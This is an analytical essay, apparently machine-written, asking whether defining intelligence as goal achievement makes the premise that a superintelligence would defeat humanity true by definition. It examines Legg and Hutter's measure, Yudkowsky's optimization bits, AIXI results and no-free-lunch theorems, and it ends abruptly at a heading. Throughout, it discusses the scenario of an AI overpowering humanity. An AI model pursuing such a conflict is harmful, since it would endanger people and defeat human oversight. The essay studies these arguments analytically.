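# Does defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals make AI risk true by definition?

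## The definition and the objection to it

Many writers on the risks of artificial intelligence define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog, a chess program, or perhaps a company. Its environment is the situation that responds to its actions and determines how well it does. A system that far exceeds humans in intelligence is usually called a superintelligence, and these writers argue that people could not stop one if its goals clashed with theirs. Critics object that this is true by definition, because the word "superintelligence" already means a system that would get its way.

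The answer is only slightly exaggerated. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) defends the case for taking AI risk seriously. He discusses the stock example of an AI that aims to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the whole world into paperclips, people included. He writes that the AI needs a sufficiently high level of instrumental intelligence (skill at finding means to whatever ends one has) to do this, because "achieving goals is exactly what instrumental intelligence is defined to be good at". His claim depends heavily on the words "sufficiently high". It may well be part of the meaning of the term that more of this skill brings more success, but that doesn't settle whether any level a machine could reach would be enough to convert the planet against human resistance.

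The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) also write in *Universal Intelligence* that an agent scoring high on their measure must, "by definition", work well over a wide range of environments. The phrase does no harm there, because they were answering a philosophical puzzle about look-up tables and not forecasting anything about humanity. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026), however, conceded in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that in giving the usual definition he had "basically defined intelligence as power".

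### The main definitions

People have defined advanced machines by what they can accomplish since at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Müller and Cannon (2021) quote the passage in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* as a summary of the whole idea. The passage also shows how easily a claim that follows from a definition can be confused with an empirical one. Good's definition does imply that the machine could out-design any human, but it doesn't imply an explosion, because each better design might be harder to improve than the one before. Only experience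 with such machines could show whether that is so.

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter gathered some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and looked for common features. They found that intelligence is a property of an individual agent interacting with its environment, that it has to do with success at some goal, and that it depends on how well the agent adapts when goals and environments change. They combined these features into the goal-achievement definition, whose wording most later authors repeat: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The definition doesn't mention learning or understanding because Legg and Hutter regard them as implicit, as the capacities that enable an agent to succeed widely. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still includes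 this definition among those that any proposal for a universal one has to consider.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned early and often about the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a similar definition. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a mind as a process that steers the future towards outcomes it prefers. Its optimization power is roughly how unlikely a randomly chosen outcome would be to rank at least as high, by the mind's own preferences, as the one it reached. He defines intelligence as "efficient optimization", which also accounts for the resources the process uses. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), he expands this to "efficient cross-domain optimization" and places Legg and Hutter's definition among those closest to his own.

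Yudkowsky's definition takes efficiency into account, so that natural selection does not count as being as intelligent as human engineers merely because it produced butterflies over 3.85 billion years. Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent is efficient or "absurdly inefficient", so long as it succeeds. On Yudkowsky's account, then, a highly intelligent agent with few resources could lose to a wasteful one with many, so the conclusion that a highly intelligent agent "would get its way" follows less directly from his definition than from theirs.

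Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, measures an entity's intelligence by how far its actions are "likely to achieve what it wants", given what it has been able to perceive. Under this version of the definition, from a 2019 passage that Müller and Cannon quote, an agent can still count as intelligent if it fails through bad luck or because of something it had no way to perceive.

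In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tentatively defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Later, when he argues that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, he takes intelligence to be roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Neither formulation mentions getting what one wants, so it takes a further argument to conclude that a superintelligence would win a struggle with humanity.

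In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe intelligence as predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen outcome. The steering half is recognisably the 2008 idea without the arithmetic.

### Why researchers define intelligence by results

Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals invites the charge of circularity, but there are several good reasons to do it. Legg and Hutter wanted a concept that would apply to humans, dogs, flies, robots and programs without bodies. Human intelligence tests don't apply this widely. An IQ score ranks a person against a human population with an average of 100, so it would mean little for machines whose performance might differ by many orders of magnitude and whose typical level rises every year. Some of the tasks in these tests are also poor evidence of intelligence outside our species. Feats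 of memory and mental arithmetic, for example, once looked like hallmarks of human intelligence but are trivial for machines. Yudkowsky makes the same complaint by imagining the Wright brothers judging their aeroplane by a "Fly-Q" test based on the abilities of the average pigeon.

One could instead define intelligence by its ingredients. The psychologist Lewis Terman called it the ability to carry on abstract thinking. Legg and Hutter reply that abstract thinking would then need a definition too. They prefer to treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, including ones that humans lack. This approach also applies to groups. Yudkowsky thinks it is fair to ask how smart a whole human economy is, and he observes in a comment under *Optimization* that producing a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, so no single engineer's brain would explain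 it.

Defining intelligence by results also avoids disputes about how a system works inside. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Many people feel that such a machine is not intelligent, however well it talks. Legg and Hutter were answering this puzzle when they wrote "by definition". For their purposes, the method is irrelevant if the machine succeeds across a huge range of problems.

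People who worry about safety like the definition mainly for this reason. If an AI wiped out humanity and somebody insisted that it was mechanical and therefore "not really intelligent", you would be, as Yudkowsky points out, "still dead". He holds that the notion of a powerful optimization process is both necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. This seems a good reason to be interested in such processes, but it also leads to the objection. If we define a category by the capacity to bring about enormous results, everything in it will have that capacity, but we won't have learned from the definition whether anything belongs to it.

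Legg and Hutter grant that one can hardly call any definition of intelligence objectively correct. Critics therefore gain little by calling the goal-achievement definition false, and must object instead to how people use it.

### Tautologies and substantive claims

A tautology here means a statement that is true because of what its words mean, so no observation could refute it. A substantive claim could be false, so evidence can count for or against it.

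A master key is a key that opens every lock in a building, so "The master key to this building opens the boiler room" is a tautology, and nobody needs to check it. "The key in the caretaker's drawer opens the boiler room" is a substantive claim, which we can test by trying the key. If the caretaker had always called that key the master key but it jammed in the boiler-room lock, the tautology would still be true, and we would stop calling his key a master key.

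The example also shows why a definition cannot establish that anything satisfies it. The phrase "master key" is just as meaningful in a building where no one key could open every lock, so finding out whether a building has a master key requires looking at its locks and keys. Similarly, "a superintelligence is very good at achieving its goals" may be true by definition, but "the system that this laboratory trains next year will be very good at achieving its goals" is a guess about a piece of engineering.

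A definition of intelligence can make some claims about intelligence true by definition and still leave others open. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. If we accept this, "intelligence tests measure intelligence" cannot be false. But "children with high scores do well at school" could still have turned out false, and Legg and Hutter report that test scores predict academic performance well. So we have to ask separately whether each claim in the argument for AI risk follows from the goal-achievement definition alone.

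### The argument in three premises

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI "is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control". The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which they shorten to "Any level of intelligence can go with any goals". The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction.

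For the present question this is too compressed. The word "and" in their opening premise joins a forecast about engineering to a claim about who would come out on top, and a person could accept either one without the other. The orthogonality thesis, for its part, concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, whereas the argument needs some reason to expect that the goals of an actual system would be bad for us. It is clearer to have three premises:

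1. People will build a superintelligence (the arrival premise).
2. In a conflict with humanity, a superintelligence would prevail (the victory premise).
3. The goals of the superintelligence would conflict with ours (the conflict premise).

If all three premises are true, humanity loses whatever the conflict is about, which might be control of its future or its survival. The arrival premise depends on the course of AI research. Russell, in *Human Compatible*, asks us only to plan for the possibility of machines that far exceed the human capacity for decision making in the real world, not to predict them. The conflict premise depends on how well developers can give a machine the goals they intend, and on whether a very capable machine would reconsider its goals. Müller and Cannon raise the second question, and Häggström replies to them. These disputes are plainly about something other than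 the meaning of "intelligence".

The objection is that the victory premise, that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, is a tautology. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, the premise means that a system far better than humans at achieving its goals would achieve its goals in a conflict with them. If being far better includes being better when humans resist, no observation could count against this. If a machine fought humanity and lost, a defender of the premise could reply that it was not a superintelligence. We wanted the premise to provide information about the world, such as how much good thinking helps against people who greatly outnumber the machine and can cut its power, but under this definition it provides none.

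An example with invented figures shows the error that results from overlooking this. A forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 that people will build a machine that outperforms humans at every cognitive task, and a probability of 0.5 that its goals would conflict with ours. She takes its victory to be certain, because a superintelligence wins by definition, so her probability of disaster is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4. But suppose that only half of the machines that outperform humans at cognitive tasks would also beat humanity in a conflict, whatever their goals. The right answer is then 0.2. She can correct her estimate by lowering the probability of victory to 0.5. Or she can keep victory true by definition and lower the probability that people build a superintelligence to 0.4, since only half of the machines she counted would meet that definition.

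Even if the objection is correct, the conclusion and the victory premise may still be true. But the victory premise would need no separate argument only if it had already been argued for elsewhere. Whether the objection is correct depends on the phrase "far better than humans at achieving its goals", especially on how one adds up success across many environments, of which a conflict with humanity is only one.

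## How goal achievement is measured

Comparing how well two agents achieve goals requires a way to score success and a way to combine scores from different situations. Yudkowsky's measure gives a score in bits to the outcome an agent reaches. Legg and Hutter's measure adds up the rewards an agent would collect in every environment that a computer could simulate. Both are exact formulas, but somebody has to choose their inputs, and that choice can change which agent scores higher.

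### Counting bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky starts with a ranking of the possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences and a measure, which is a rule for how much each outcome counts. If the number of outcomes is finite, we can count them.

Suppose that a factory machine has ten on/off switches, which allow 1,024 settings, and that an agent wants the machine to produce as much as possible. To score the setting it ends up with, we do the following:

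1. Rank all 1,024 settings by how much the machine produces.
2. Count the settings at least as good as the one the agent reached, including that one. Say there are 8.
3. Divide by the total: 8/1,024 = 1/128.
4. Take the negative base-2 logarithm: −log₂(1/128) = 7 bits.

Each additional bit halves the chance that a random setting would do as well, so a random setting would match an agent with 20 bits about once in a million tries. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable when the odds are very small. Yudkowsky remarks, for example, that you would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

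The score depends heavily on the ranking. If the agent had wanted a quiet machine, and half of the settings were at least as quiet as the one it chose, the same setting would score 1 bit.

The score also depends on the measure over outcomes. If a lamp on the machine can glow red or green, but only in the eight best settings, and we list the two colours as separate outcomes, there are 16 good outcomes out of 1,032 instead of 8 out of 1,024. The score drops from 7 bits to about 6 because we described the machine in more detail. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post complained that the number seemed to reflect the size of the problem more than anything else. A machine with ten switches has only 1,024 settings, so nobody can score more than 10 bits on it.

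Weighting each outcome by how probable it would be if the agent did nothing makes the measure less arbitrary. The 2023 post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses this default distribution, so 2 bits means that an outcome at least this good had a one-in-four chance of happening by default. If the factory's switches would end up in one of the eight best settings a quarter of the time anyway, our agent's 7 bits fall to 2.

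This gives the number a clear meaning, but someone has to specify what would have happened by default. A commenter under the 2023 post pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the default distribution has to differ between the two places. Working out how it differs requires already knowing which tasks are easy and which are hard, which is close to what we were trying to measure. The same commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but if we count outcomes, pressing the first scores vastly higher.

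### Effort, and attempts at repair

The bits measure ignores how much time, how many resources and how many attempts the agent used. A commenter under *Optimization* objected that if we ignore these, the best method is usually exhaustive search. An agent that tries all 1,024 settings and keeps the best one scores 10 bits, while a skilled engineer who tries five and finds one of the top eight scores 7. Few people would conclude that the first agent is more intelligent.

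The objection is weaker against an actual system with a deadline. With time for only 30 trials, blind search will typically reach between 5 and 6 bits, and the engineer does better. The objection applies fully to the idea that an algorithm has some amount of optimization power regardless of what hardware it runs on and how long it runs.

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky proposes measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. Someone had suggested that he measure an AI's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, but he thought that using more of these resources to get the same result should lower the measure. If we divide by the number of trials, exhaustive search gets about 0.01 bits per trial and the engineer gets 1.4.

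But the ranking of two agents can change if we count seconds, energy or money instead of trials. We must also decide whose effort to count. Yudkowsky notes in *Measuring Optimization Power* that the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did their work once, while the machine has to search again in every game. A further question is whether dividing by resources also separates intelligence from wealth.

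Legg and Hutter reject this kind of correction as "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition needn't mention them. If they are avoidable, it would be odd to deny that a vastly powerful machine was intelligent because it used a lot of computation. They add that a rat with human-level problem-solving ability wouldn't strike us as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They think efficiency matters, but as a separate quantity, measured as intelligence per unit of computation.

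The 2023 post discusses a different weakness. A ranking records the order of outcomes but not the distances between them. Coming second out of three seems a greater achievement if second place is almost as good as first than if it is barely better than third. To capture this we need utilities, numbers that express how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. Like temperatures, utilities have an arbitrary zero point and unit. Adding 100 to every utility or doubling them all doesn't change what the agent would choose, so it shouldn't change a good measure of optimization either.

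One repair measures every utility from the worst outcome. The score then depends on what share of the utility expected by default, above that floor, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Suppose four equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 1, 1 and 2. The best outcome accounts for 2 of the 4 units, so reaching it scores 1 bit. If we add an imaginary outcome with utility −1,000 and no chance of happening, every real outcome is at least 1,000 units above the floor. The best one then accounts for only about a quarter of the total, so reaching it scores almost 2 bits, even though the agent and its situation haven't changed.

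In another approach, John Wentworth turns utilities into a probability distribution in which better outcomes are more probable. An agent that maximises its expected utility also minimises the average number of bits needed to describe what happens under that distribution. The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't produce a usable score. The number of bits by which one action beats another is just the difference in their expected utilities, so doubling all the utilities doubles the bits. The 2023 post's review ends with the search for a measure still open.

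A reader of the post suggested that optimization, unlike agency, may need only an ordering of outcomes. If so, the lack of utilities isn't much of a defect in Yudkowsky's version, though the measure would still depend on the choice of ranking and default distribution.

### Adding up rewards across environments

The bits measure scores one outcome in one situation. Legg and Hutter set out to score an agent across all situations at once, with this formula:

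Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ^π

Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence. The other symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that takes everything the agent has seen, done and received so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, which is also a rule. It gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
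- Σ_μ means that we add up the results for every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V_μ^π is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it on a chosen "reference machine".
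- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of program length.

One of Legg and Hutter's example environments is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one. If they are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count of the results will find a better policy and so have a higher V for that environment.

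Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't include the agent's own preferences. Each environment determines what earns reward, and every agent's only goal is to collect it. Whoever chooses the environments therefore also chooses the goals, whereas in Yudkowsky's measure the goals are the agent's own. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the universe has no built-in reward for particular agents, and that a more accurate model would include a separate goal system.

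The environments are weighted because the list is infinite and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight on the basis of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. They argue that an intelligent agent bets on the simple pattern, so the measure should reward such bets on average.

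The intelligent choice doesn't always succeed. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out a row of ten-dollar notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". Each "Yes" wins the note until the thirteenth, when he shoots anyone who says "Yes". Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter still count "Yes" as the intelligent answer, because it was most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

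*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which draws on the study of decisions with missing data, supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for weighting those environments. The disagreement matters because the weights can determine which of two agents scores higher. Suppose, for example, that there are only three environments: a guessing game, a market, and a dispute with a group of people.

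| | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 1/2 | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| Market | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Dispute with people | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | 0.55 | 0.5375 |

Agent A is slightly more intelligent by this measure, although B does far better in two of the three environments. If the guessing game instead has a weight of 1/8 and the dispute a weight of 1/2, B scores 0.725 and A about 0.27, even though neither agent has changed.

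Legg and Hutter's weights give some results that seem right. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, and a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. Legg and Hutter are much less sure how people would score. Because the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, they wonder whether our universal intelligence is really so high compared with that of some machine learning algorithms. They say this is difficult to know without experiments.

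Those experiments would be hard to run, since no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Hutter suggested testing an agent on a random sample of environments. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning we can approach the true value but never finish calculating it. They say that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

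### The choice of reference machine

The weights depend on program length, which depends on the reference machine, and the reference machine works much like a programming language. A chess environment takes one short line in a language with a built-in command for chess, but it might take pages in another language and would then count for much less. In the table above, the original weights correspond to programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits. A machine on which the lengths were 3, 2 and 1 bits would reverse the weights and put B ahead.

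Changing the machine has a limited effect on the weights, because any universal machine can imitate any other by running a fixed translation program. If that program is 10 bits long, no environment's description grows by more than 10 bits, and no weight shrinks by more than a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the machine could still alter the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

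Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect could be. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, given everything it has observed and the weights on all the environments. No computer could run it, but it has the highest possible Υ by construction, as long as it and the measure use the same reference machine. They assumed rewards between 0 and 1, finitely many possible actions and perceptions, and a discount on later rewards that keeps the total finite. They allowed any universal machine as the reference, however contrived.

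Their simplest proof starts with AIXI built on an ordinary machine and finds the first action it takes. It then defines an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent's first action is that one, and the maximum reward forever if it is any other. This environment gets 99.9% of the total weight, and all the others share the rest. Every environment still has some weight, so the new weighting meets the formal requirements. Under it, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999.

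Leike and Hutter also kept the measure the same and changed AIXI's own assumptions. An AIXI that starts out nearly certain that any departure from some prescribed behaviour leads to zero reward forever will stick to that behaviour unless its expected reward is already very low. Since it never departs, it never learns that the belief is false. If the prescribed behaviour is bad enough, AIXI's score falls close to the lowest possible. Conversely, any behaviour that a computer could produce, even doing nothing, scores close to the highest possible under some choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

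That is a strong phrase for a result about rigged machines. They call those machines unnatural, and they don't show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would greatly change how two ordinary agents compare. Legg and Hutter's expectation could still be correct for natural machines. But no one had a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller had looked for one by asking how easily universal machines simulate one another, and found that the distribution he was seeking doesn't exist.

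We might instead require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs, but we would still have to choose the standard machine, and the requirement isn't very strict. For example, the rigged machine that keeps AIXI obedient so long as its prospects are above 0.001 needs at most 10 extra bits to imitate the machine from which it was built. Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, had already proved that Legg and Hutter's measure is unbiased only if we place some constraint on the reference machine.

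Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent can do better than AIXI in any environment without doing worse in another. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that this wouldn't make AIXI a good driver. You would be safer with Google's self-driving system, because it starts with a good deal of knowledge about our world. Leike and Hutter went further and proved that every agent is Pareto optimal when all computable environments are considered, so the property doesn't set AIXI apart. For any agent, however foolish, one can construct an environment that rewards its choices and punishes those of all other agents.

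### The no-free-lunch theorems

Critics of the idea of general intelligence sometimes cite a theorem that David Wolpert and W. G. Macready published in 1997. It applies to algorithms that search for a good value of an unknown function by trying one point after another, without repeating any. The function has finitely many points and possible values. Averaged over all possible functions, with each counted equally, every such algorithm performs the same.

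A small example shows why. Suppose there are two boxes, each holding a coin or nothing, so there are four possible arrangements. One searcher always opens the left box first and the other always opens the right. If all four arrangements are equally likely, each searcher finds a coin on the first try half the time. With more boxes, a searcher could adjust its plan to what it had already found, but this wouldn't help, because if all arrangements are equally likely, the opened boxes carry no information about the others.

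The theorem holds under a weaker condition than equal weighting. Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint showed that it holds if and only if functions with the same values in different places are equally probable, as reported in Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*. In our example, this means that "left only" and "right only" must have the same probability. Suppose that both boxes are full with probability 0.7 and that the other three arrangements have probability 0.1 each. The distribution is far from uniform, but each searcher still succeeds 80% of the time. If instead "left only" has probability 1/2 and the others 1/6 each, the left-first searcher succeeds two times in three and the right-first searcher one time in three.

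The condition probably fails in practice. Igel and Toussaint argue in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that the classes of problem people care about are unlikely to satisfy it. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that for functions of real numbers, where the set of points is infinite, the no-free-lunch result holds only in a few extreme cases.

The no-free-lunch theorems don't show that general intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply to critics that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, since they don't weight environments equally. They are right about the original theorem, but Hibbard later proved a no-free-lunch result for a version of their measure adapted to finite machines. Everitt and colleagues found that when simple functions get more weight, as in Legg and Hutter's scheme, some search algorithms beat others, but not by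 much. Under weak assumptions, no algorithm that a computer can run finds a function's maximum much faster than random guessing.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says that a search algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the distribution of problems it actually meets. He doesn't read his theorems as a claim that all problems are equally likely. One therefore has to argue that the real distribution differs from a uniform one in a way that suits the algorithm in question, as in the last version of the boxes, and not just that it differs.

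Wolpert illustrates this with two scientists who choose between the same prediction methods. One picks the method that did best on held-out data, and the other picks the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, they predict unseen cases equally well. Almost nobody would side with the second scientist, but the preference for the first rests on an assumption about the world that Wolpert says is very hard to write down. Yudkowsky similarly argues that optimization is futile for an agent with completely disordered preferences, however orderly its world is, just as thinking is useless in a world without order.

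### What "more intelligent" depends on

A price index works in much the same way. Whether Oslo is more expensive than Lisbon depends on the basket of goods we price in both cities. Once we fix the basket, the answer is a matter of fact, not taste, and could have been different. The basket can also be a good or bad match for what households buy. Likewise, "This machine is more intelligent than that one" has a definite meaning once we fix how to rank outcomes and weight environments, and those weights amount to a claim about which environments matter.

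The charge of tautology is therefore too quick if it rests on the assumption that "far more intelligent than humans" has one fixed meaning that already includes victory over them. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, a conflict with humanity is one environment among infinitely many, and it would carry almost no weight because an environment containing billions of people presumably takes a very long program to specify. A machine could easily outscore us on simple games and still lose that conflict. In the invented table, people would have reason to fear B in a dispute, even though A is more intelligent.

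Alternatively, we could give nearly all the weight to the conflict with humanity. A high enough score would then guarantee victory, and the victory premise would be true by definition, as the critics say. But we could no longer learn that a machine has such a score by watching it prove theorems or write software, since those tasks would hardly count. We would need evidence about how it would fare against us, which the definition seemed to make unnecessary.

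The bits measure needs the same kind of evidence. To say that an AI has steered the world into a one-in-a-million outcome, we have to estimate what would have happened without it, including what people would have done.

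## What follows from the definition and what does not

The victory premise is true by definition only on the every-contest reading of "far exceeds humans in intelligence", in which a superintelligence gets a better result than humans in each environment, including a conflict with humanity. It is not true by definition on the average reading, in which a superintelligence gets a much better total score than humans across many environments, as in Legg and Hutter's measure.

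### A superintelligence that wins every contest

The critics are right if the definition means that a more intelligent system does better than humans in every environment. A conflict with humans is one of those environments, so such a system does better in it by definition.

But the arrival premise is now that people will build a system that would, among other things, defeat all of humanity. As with a score that gives nearly all its weight to the conflict, success at other tasks can't establish this without some reason to think that a machine with those skills would also win a conflict. The victory premise was supposed to supply that reason, but with this definition it no longer does.

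Taken literally, the every-contest reading also requires something impossible. Grace (2022) notes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that no machine can win more often than the best humans at tic-tac-toe. Legg and Hutter describe a complicated environment that gives every agent the maximum reward whatever it does, so no agent can outperform another there. A weaker requirement would be that the machine do at least as well as humans everywhere and better somewhere. This is impossible too, because Leike and Hutter's theorem implies that every agent, including a human being, is Pareto optimal over all computable environments. A machine that outperforms a human in one environment will therefore do worse in some other, odd environment that rewards the human's mistakes.

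A defender will say that nobody meant such contrived cases, and will restrict the list to contests that could realistically arise. That is fair, but the argument then depends on whether the list includes a conflict with humanity. If it does, the victory premise is true by definition, and anyone who asserts the arrival premise has to show that the machine would win. If it doesn't, the victory premise could be false.

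### A superintelligence that does better on average

The victory premise can fail on the average reading. Suppose agent A in the table of invented rewards is a machine and agent B stands for humans. A has a slightly higher total, but in the dispute with people it gets only 0.2 and B gets 0.9.

A's lead over B may be too small to count as "far exceeds." If the machine improved until it earned the maximum reward of 1 in both the guessing game and the market, but still got 0.2 in the dispute, its total would rise to 0.775, more than 40% above B's. On the average reading, it would then be far more intelligent than we are, yet it would do badly in the dispute, even if that is the contest that decides humanity's future.

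Under Legg and Hutter's actual weights, an agent's total score is a much weaker guide to how it would do in any one contest. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost completely on the few that don't. An environment whose shortest program is 100 bits long has a weight of 2^(−100). If two agents earned identical rewards everywhere except in one such environment, where one got everything and the other got nothing, their totals would differ by less than 10^(−30), and no test could detect the difference. A conflict with humanity would surely take a much longer program to specify, so it would count for even less.

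Legg and Hutter say that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and "reasonably well in many complex ones also", so it could still lose in some. An agent can also lose to one with a lower total score. Deep Blue would win at chess against a crude learning program that has a higher total.

High average performance is still a reason for concern, because a machine that learned quickly in thousands of unrelated environments would probably learn quickly in a conflict too. But this is a prediction about the world, and it needs evidence on whether success in familiar tasks carries over to new contests.

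The word "humans" is also ambiguous, since it can mean individual people or humanity as a whole. Nick Bostrom's definition requires greatly exceeding human performance in "virtually all domains of interest", which falls somewhere between the two readings. Even if those domains include strategy and politics, a machine could outdo every individual at them and still be less capable than eight billion people working together. Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, defines superhuman systems as somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and she treats the claim that they could overpower humanity as a further step that needs its own defence.

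Her example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and which, by her figures, took a hundred thousand people several years. It needed all those people and years even though John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his intelligence, worked on it. She says we are wrong "by a factor of about a hundred thousand" if we expect a mind somewhat smarter than one person to make better weapons than a whole society can.

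She also gives a case that favours the machine. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve a problem of difficulty 10. Adding more mathematicians doesn't help, so the first machine to solve a 10 surpasses all of humanity at solving hard problems, even though it is only a little better than the best human. Whether a machine that outperforms every individual also outperforms humanity therefore depends on the task.

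An AI system's lead over humans also depends on the date of the comparison. Grace observes that an AI system for making art would be much faster than a person of 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than a person of late 2022, who could use image generators. A machine that outscores unaided humans by a wide margin might have a much smaller lead over humans who use other machines. Grace still guesses that AI systems would easily do better than humans at drawing on recorded knowledge and at coordinating with each other. But she has to argue for this, because it doesn't follow from her definition of "superhuman".

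### Separate scores and actual contests

Even a complete table of scores wouldn't include a contest between the machine and humanity. Legg and Hutter consider it an advantage of their measure that an agent's score is "independent of the performance of other possible agents", because this puts all agents on one scale. That is useful for comparing algorithms, but in our table, A's 0.2 and B's 0.9 come from disputes with the same group of people, and A and B never face each other.

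Two players' scores against a third opponent can be correct and still predict the wrong winner when the two play each other. Suppose we test two players of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock. One always chooses paper and wins every round, and the other always chooses scissors and loses every round. If the two then play each other, the scissors player wins every time.

Legg and Hutter's framework allows environments that contain other agents, so we could put the rival inside the environment. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) studied the effect of doing this in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*. They started from an existing test in which an agent moves around a small network of cells and collects rewards that another figure leaves behind. In earlier trials of this kind of test, humans had usually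 scored about the same as relatively simple learning programs. The researchers suggest this may be because the test hardly ever contained other agents, so it gave too little weight to the ability to deal with them.

In the competitive version, agents that reach the same cell split its reward equally, so an agent that would collect the full reward alone gets half if an equally good rival arrives at the same moment. Its score changes because of the rival, even though its skills are the same.

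The measure is circular because the difficulty of a game depends on the opponent's intelligence, so we have to know how intelligent the opponent is before we can interpret a good result. Choosing opponents at random would let us compare two agents but would not give a universal scale. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues discuss a proposal to avoid this circularity by using successive generations of agents. It starts with a population of mostly very simple agents, lets them interact, and tends to replace those that do badly, so that each generation is harder to compete with than the one before. They say the process appears intractable, but they think it gives some clues about how to choose the agents for a test.

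The same difficulty arises with a conflict between a machine and humanity. To calculate how well the machine would do, we would first have to describe humanity as an opponent, including how quickly people would notice the threat and whether governments would cooperate. We could use that description in Legg and Hutter's formula, but we would have to get it from somewhere else.

AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, has trouble with opponents of its own kind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below. No program can approximate AIXI itself in this way, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is not among those AIXI considers, and theorems that assume the true environment is among them do not apply. Humans are presumably easier to compute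 than AIXI, so this doesn't suggest that AIXI would do badly against us. But results about an ideal agent on its own do not automatically extend to a struggle between equals, and humans with similar machines on their side might come closer to being equals.

### Moving the uncertainty

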